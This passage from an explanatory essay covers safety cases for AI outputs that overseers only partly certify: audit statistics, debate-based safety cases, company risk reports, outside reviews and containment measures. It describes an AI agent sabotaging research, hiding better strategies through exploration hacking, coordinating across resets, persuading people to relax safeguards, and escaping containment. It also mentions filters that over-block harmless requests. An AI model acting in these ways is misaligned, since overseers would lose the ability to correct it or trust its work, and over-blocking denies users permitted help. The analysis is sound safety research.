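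A better overseer can also shrink the remainder without lowering standards. Anthropic was under pressure to reduce its fallbacks. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reports that some users had complained about its filters blocking harmless requests even before Fable 5. In August 2026, Anthropic cut biology fallbacks by about 85% by rewriting the classifier's rules in more detail and retraining it. Fable 5.1 then reduced cybersecurity interventions by about 60% per session, partly through more precise classifiers and partly because Anthropic now allowed the model to search for software vulnerabilities. The 60% figure does not show how much each change contributed, which matters because better classifiers make fewer mistakes at the same level of caution, while allowing a new kind of task means accepting a different risk.

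A deployer who lowers a threshold should audit the newly certified outputs separately. If 9 of 150 audited outputs from this group were faulty, the 95% confidence interval for the group's fault rate would be about 3% to 11%, entirely above the old average of 2%. A random audit of 150 from all 700 certified outputs would include only about 21 from the new group, too few to reveal the problem.

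## Safety cases when only part of the output is certified

After choosing a threshold and a fallback, the deployer in the thousand-output example may have to convince a regulator or a customer that the whole deployment is safe. Their safety case would probably start from the simple argument that the deployment is safe because the certified outputs are safe and the fallback handles the rest.

### Where the argument can fail

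The conclusion depends on four premises. Each has at least one *defeater*, the usual safety-case term for a possibility that would undermine the argument if true.

| Premise | Defeater |
|---|---|
| Certified outputs contain no unacceptable faults | The overseer certifies a severe fault |
| Future outputs resemble those used to test the overseer | The mix of cases changes |
| Every uncertified output goes to a safe fallback | The fallback does harm, or some outputs bypass the overseer |
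| Outputs that are safe one by one are also safe together | Several safe outputs combine to do harm |

Precision gives every fault the same weight. The overseer in the example falsely certifies 12 outputs a day. The deployer can probably tolerate 12 misspelled names, but one of the 12 faults could be a wrong dosage.

Precision also depends on the share of outputs that are faulty. Suppose users bring harder tasks and that share doubles from 10% to 20%. If the overseer still certifies 12% of faulty outputs and about 65% of sound ones, then out of every 1,000 outputs it certifies 24 faulty ones and 523 sound ones. The fault rate among certified outputs rises from 2% to 4.4%.

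A fallback can do harm by leaving a job half finished, and some outputs may never reach the overseer. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier and raised its rating of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. A record of verdicts would not reveal such a gap, because it covers only the outputs the overseer saw.

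Harmful combinations of outputs are the hardest to rule out. One code change might let a service read a file, and another might write a password into that file. Each is harmless without the other. The 600 outputs certified in one day form 179,700 pairs and almost 36 million groups of three, so the overseer cannot check them all. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, describe a similar problem with research papers, whose framing can mislead even when every statement is true. They expect that checking a paper for false claims would miss this.

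### Three kinds of safety case

A deployer can avoid some of these premises by using only certified outputs. The safety case must then show that doing without the uncertified outputs is safe, but not that they are sound. This works best with a formal verifier, whose certificates hold for any mix of cases. The deployer in the example would lose 307 sound outputs a day and would still have to show that the 12 false certifications are tolerable.

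Alternatively, the deployer can release the remainder and defend it with a separate argument. That argument might be that the system is too weak to cause serious harm, that containment keeps faulty outputs away from anything valuable, or that people can reverse the damage. The remainder's 43 faults a day add up to about 15,700 a year. If one in a thousand is severe, there would be nearly 16 severe faults a year, and safeguards would have to stop 99.4% of them to bring the expected number below 0.1 a year.

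Reversibility also depends on someone noticing the harm in time. A backup can restore a deleted database if someone notices the loss before the backup expires, but nobody can make a leaked password secret again.

The deployer can also accept a known error rate when each error costs little. Suppose the system drafts refund decisions and no refund can exceed $50. Even if the deployer releases the whole remainder, the 55 faults that reach customers each day cost at most $2,750. An ordinary audit can estimate the error rate well enough for this purpose, and the overseer mainly saves money. The argument fails if errors cost more together than separately. If 55 customers discover the same loophole on the same day, they may tell others about it, and the number of faulty refunds would then rise.

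### Severe faults are too rare to count

Most deployers cannot cap the cost of an error so neatly. Suppose the deployer withholds everything uncertified and wants fewer than 0.1 severe faults a year among the certified outputs, or one every ten years on average. At 600 a day, the overseer certifies 219,000 outputs a year, so the rate of severe faults must stay below

0.1 / 219,000 ≈ 4.6 in 10 million.

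The overseer makes 12 false certifications a day, or 4,380 a year. To meet the target, no more than about one in 44,000 of these could be severe.

If *n* audits find no severe faults, the fault rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Showing that the system meets the target would therefore take about 6.6 million audits with no severe faults, which is as many outputs as the overseer certifies in 30 years. At ten minutes each, these audits would take about 600 person-years, and the system would change many times before the auditors finished. If they instead checked every certified output for one year and found no severe faults, they could conclude only that the expected number is below 3 a year, which is 30 times the target.

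Sampling alone therefore cannot support the claim. The deployer can support it better by splitting it into parts and testing each one. In the invented example below, the limits multiply to 0.09 severe faults a year among the system's 365,000 outputs. The last column gives the number of failure-free tests that would establish all three limits together with 95% confidence.

| Quantity | Limit | Tests needed |
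|---|---|---|
| Share of outputs with a severe fault | 1 in 10,000 | 41,000 audits |
| Share of severe faults that the overseer certifies | 1 in 20 | 80 planted faults |
| Share of those that containment then fails to stop | 1 in 20 | 80 containment trials |

This is about four person-years of audits plus 160 tests of the safeguards, which a large company could manage. But the calculation depends on how well the planted faults represent real ones. People plant the faults they can think of, and an accident may come from a severe fault that nobody thought of. The safeguards may also share a weakness. If containment failed on half of the severe faults that the overseer certifies, the expected number would rise to 0.9 a year, nine times the target. To rule this out, the deployer has to run the containment trials on faults that got past the overseer, which are hard to collect if the overseer is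 good.

### A safety case built on debate

Buhl and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, sketch a safety case for an AI system whose work people cannot check directly. Their hypothetical system is a research agent somewhat more capable than people. It works in an offline data centre on questions such as how to store context efficiently in another AI system. After perhaps 12 hours it sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre. (A second copy, which cannot run code, talks with the researchers and needs a separate safety case.) Buhl and colleagues mainly analyse the danger of sabotage, such as faked data or a false result.

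The agent learns through prover-estimator debate, in which Bob estimates how likely Alice's subclaims are to be true. The safety case makes four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to an equilibrium, in which neither could gain much by changing its strategy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a small share of cases.
3. Further training during deployment keeps this share small.
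4. A system that errs this rarely cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Buhl and colleagues support the claim about mistakes by comparing debate with an imaginary process that works through every possible argument and counterargument and asks human judges to settle every branch. Running this process would take far too much work. A developer would need a proof that debate gives nearly the same answers, and separate evidence that those answers are true.

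An agent may make more errors in deployment than in training, either because the tasks change or because it behaved well only because it was in training. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose continuing to train the agent throughout deployment. Every action the agent takes goes through a debate, and after every *k* actions the developer retrains the agent with the same rewards as before. If new kinds of task cause more mistakes, and if the debates detect them, the agent's reward falls and the next update corrects the agent.

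The agent can still do damage before the next update, so the setting has to be low-stakes. Buhl and colleagues take their definition from Paul Christiano: a small number of decisions can do only a small amount of damage. Let *H* be the most that a single decision can cost. The setting is low-stakes if *H* × *k* is small compared with everything at stake. Apart from a constant factor, the total loss over *T* decisions, compared with a perfectly aligned system, is then at most

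*H* × *k* × √*T* + *H* × *e* × *T*,

where *e* is the share of mistakes that remains after training. The part with √*T* is the cost of learning, and the part with *e* is the cost of mistakes that training never removes. Suppose *H* is $100, *k* is 100 and *e* is 0.1%, and take the constant as 1. After a million decisions, learning has cost up to $10 per decision. After 10 billion, it has cost up to 10 cents. The remaining mistakes cost up to 10 cents per decision however long the deployment lasts. If a single decision could destroy the company, *H* would be so large that the formula would promise nothing.

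### How many bad actions sabotage would take

Nobody knows which mistakes the debates miss or how much harm those mistakes do. Buhl and colleagues therefore assume the worst case, in which the agent uses every remaining mistake as an adversary would. The safety case then has to show that successful sabotage takes at least some number *Z* of bad actions and that the agent cannot take that many in one run.

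Suppose a run has 1,000 actions, the error rate is 1% and sabotage takes 30 bad actions. A run would contain 10 bad actions on average, and if they occurred at random, fewer than one run in a million would contain at least 30. But an agent that chose its mistakes would not spread them at random. It could behave perfectly in 99 runs and badly throughout the hundredth, and its error rate would still be 1%. Retraining would not prevent this if the debates missed those mistakes. A convincing safety case would need a limit on errors within each run, which is harder to establish than an average error rate.

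As a further check on the finished paper, the developers train another copy of the model to assess papers. They hold several debates on each paper and use it only if it passes every one. If each debate had an independent 10% chance of missing a false result, all five of five debates would miss it once in 100,000 times. But a false result that exploits a blind spot of the judges would be as likely to pass all five debates as to pass one.

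Buhl and colleagues list other ways in which the low-stakes claim could fail. Continued training may make the agent more capable, so that it needs fewer bad actions to cause harm. The agent may mislead researchers slightly in many papers over a long period. Copies in different runs may coordinate by interfering with the reset, or act alike without communicating because they are the same system. In an online discussion of the sketch, one member of the team called this claim the weakest part and wrote that the sketch had not stressed enough that the safeguards might not stay in place, for example because the AI system persuades someone to relax them.

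Buhl and colleagues also acknowledge weaknesses in the other claims. They expect good human judgments to be among the hardest things to secure, and they offer no evidence that an argument's conclusion survives small errors in its parts. Researchers may know some things, such as which experiment looks promising, from long experience and find them hard to defend step by step. A dishonest debater might also use the same word in different senses in different subclaims, and prover-estimator debate would not catch this. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument "is not strong with current techniques".

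For high-stakes settings, they suggest having the system propose many actions and debating them before it takes any. They also think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about severe errors than about trivial ones, so the remaining mistakes would mostly be harmless. It would help a great deal with the severe-fault calculation if this were true, but nobody has shown that it is, and an AI system trying to cause harm would look for exceptions.

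### The exploration guarantee

Training can reinforce only what a model tries. A model could preserve a dishonest strategy by deliberately not trying better ones, so that training never rewarded them. Researchers call this exploration hacking. In debate, one debater might be able to make a decisive objection to the other's argument but never raise it. The rewards would level off, and the developer would wrongly conclude that the debaters had reached their best strategies.

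The safety case therefore needs an "exploration guarantee", evidence that the models are not passing up high rewards. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to get one and call this a major gap. One idea is to keep training Bob while Alice's strategy stays fixed. If Alice's rewards hardly fall, that is some evidence that Alice had not been holding back. Another idea is to train a separate model to predict how much reward further exploration would bring. Buhl and colleagues prefer this problem to detecting hidden goals directly, because a developer can at least define what it means to pass up reward.

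One critic in the online discussion objected that the guarantee contains most of the difficulty of alignment, because ensuring that an AI system reveals everything people could verify is not obviously easier than aligning it. Suppose the system knows a password that people could check but could never guess. A random password of 20 letters and digits has about 7 × 10³⁵ possibilities, so the right one will never come up in training and be rewarded. A complete guarantee would have to show that the system would reveal even this password. The critic also expected rewards to keep rising with more training, so a developer would not know when the debaters were good enough.

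The objection seems right about a worst-case guarantee. It is less damaging to the safety case that Buhl and colleagues make, which concerns a system only slightly better than people and allows some mistakes. The critic agreed that handling particular forms of exploration hacking at particular levels of capability "seems very doable". But the developer would then be relying on experiments and judgment for a crucial step, showing that training had reached an equilibrium. The theorems about debate would still establish what happens at equilibrium, but the evidence for that step would be much weaker than a proof.

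### Whether answerable questions are enough

Prover-estimator debate gives no answer when every available argument is too unstable. Buhl and colleagues point out that this keeps it safe for all questions but makes it useful only for some. In the same discussion, Irving and Wei Dai disagreed about whether an AI system with this restriction would be useful enough.

Dai worried that debates would raise kinds of question people had never considered. People might answer in confusion, or need years of philosophical reflection to answer well. Irving hoped for protocols that recognise such questions and report uncertainty. He conceded that debate will not be competitive if the questions on which people need AI advice are too far from anything they can judge.

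Irving defended imperfect theories by comparing them to Newtonian physics, which is wrong but works across a large range of cases. Dai replied that people cannot formally describe where their philosophical theories are right. Dai argued that an AI system that answered every physics question with Newton's theory would be disastrous, especially if it had adversaries.

Irving answered that the system should abstain outside the range where people have tested the theory. Physicists could see the limits of Newton's theory long before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Similarly, an overseer with only the old theory could recognise that a question lies beyond its tested range, even if the AI system has already worked out the new one. People would then be unable to use some of what the system has worked out, which Irving called a "capability cap". He acknowledged that the cap would be fatal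 if people needed the better theory to survive a contest between rival AI systems, but thought that situation might not arise.

Dai thought decision theory, the study of rational choice, was far more confusing than this comparison suggests. That is a serious problem for Irving's answer, because physicists can measure speed and size to tell when they have left the range they tested, but no similar measurement shows when a philosophical question is of a new kind. The answer is more convincing for the research agent that Buhl and colleagues describe, since they exclude value judgments and later experiments can expose many wrong answers about AI research. Even in that case, a developer who accepts a cap may have to compete with others who don't.

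### Relying on limited capability

AI companies' current safety arguments depend much less on certificates. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight claims about the danger that its models might act against people's interests in high-stakes settings. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning roughly that they could not do much serious harm unnoticed. Others are that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from most other kinds of misalignment, with separate arguments for reversible and irreversible threats. Anthropic considered it only "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if severe misalignment did pervade a model's behaviour without anyone knowing.

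Unlike certification, an argument from limited capability covers all of a system's outputs. If a system cannot cause a catastrophe, it cannot do so through certified outputs, the uncertified remainder or a combination of the two. But the argument stops holding as models improve. Anthropic says one limitation of its case is that covert capabilities may be stronger than it believes and may change suddenly with scale. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company's overall rating for this danger rose from "very low" to "low" between its first two risk reports.

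In October, METR published an outside review of this argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). As a best guess, the reviewers also thought the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence did.

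The review was light and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, though it removed nothing. Still, Jurkovic and colleagues draw an important distinction between risk that is low because of good safeguards and risk that is low because the model is weak. The first may stay low when a more capable model arrives, but the second has to be assessed again for each new model.

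A safety case that depends on a model being too weak to cause harm also needs capability tests that the model can still fail. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), a second review with much more access to Anthropic's private data, examines the risk that models might automate research and development. It agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed their early warning threshold. By then, Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress.

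In an earlier review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic's February conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but found the supporting evidence poor. Part of that evidence was a survey about how people used the model, with too small a sample and too few response options. Anthropic's summary of the survey also counted one missing response as a negative answer, which is the same mistake as scoring an abstention as a verdict. METR would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, including its own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. A deployer who needs a safety case before release would not have that evidence.

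### OpenAI's safety cases

From 20 September to 1 October 2026, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a containment failure had given a research model limited access to the internet. During the pause it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to document safety in a structured way before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". OpenAI thinks it is difficult to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power because each advance in AI capability brings new complexity. A model keeps changing during training, whereas an aircraft manufacturer can certify a design and then build it many times.

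OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* followed in November. OpenAI now uses safety cases and requires one review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order.

These measures limit what a faulty output can do, whether or not an overseer has judged it. In Buhl and colleagues' terms, a quick halt limits how many bad actions a system can take before someone intervenes. But the 35 seconds begin when someone gives the order to halt. A thousand agents that each act once a second could take 35,000 actions in that time, and many more before anyone notices a problem. Stopping the system afterwards achieves little against a threat that takes a single action, such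 as sending out a stolen password.

Outsiders may also be unable to check such safety cases. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that companies' current claims about losing control of AI are too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. A good score on an alignment benchmark, for instance, may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark. Cotra therefore thinks talk of auditing safety cases is premature, and that companies and independent investigators should first produce and publish much more evidence, in enough detail for other scientists to reach their own conclusions.

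A deployer with a partly certified system could publish the number of outputs with each verdict, the results of random audits of the certified outputs and the remainder, and the number of sampled outputs that the auditors could not judge. Other researchers could then recalculate the bounds. Publishing the planted faults would be riskier, because later models might train on them and learn to recognise the test.
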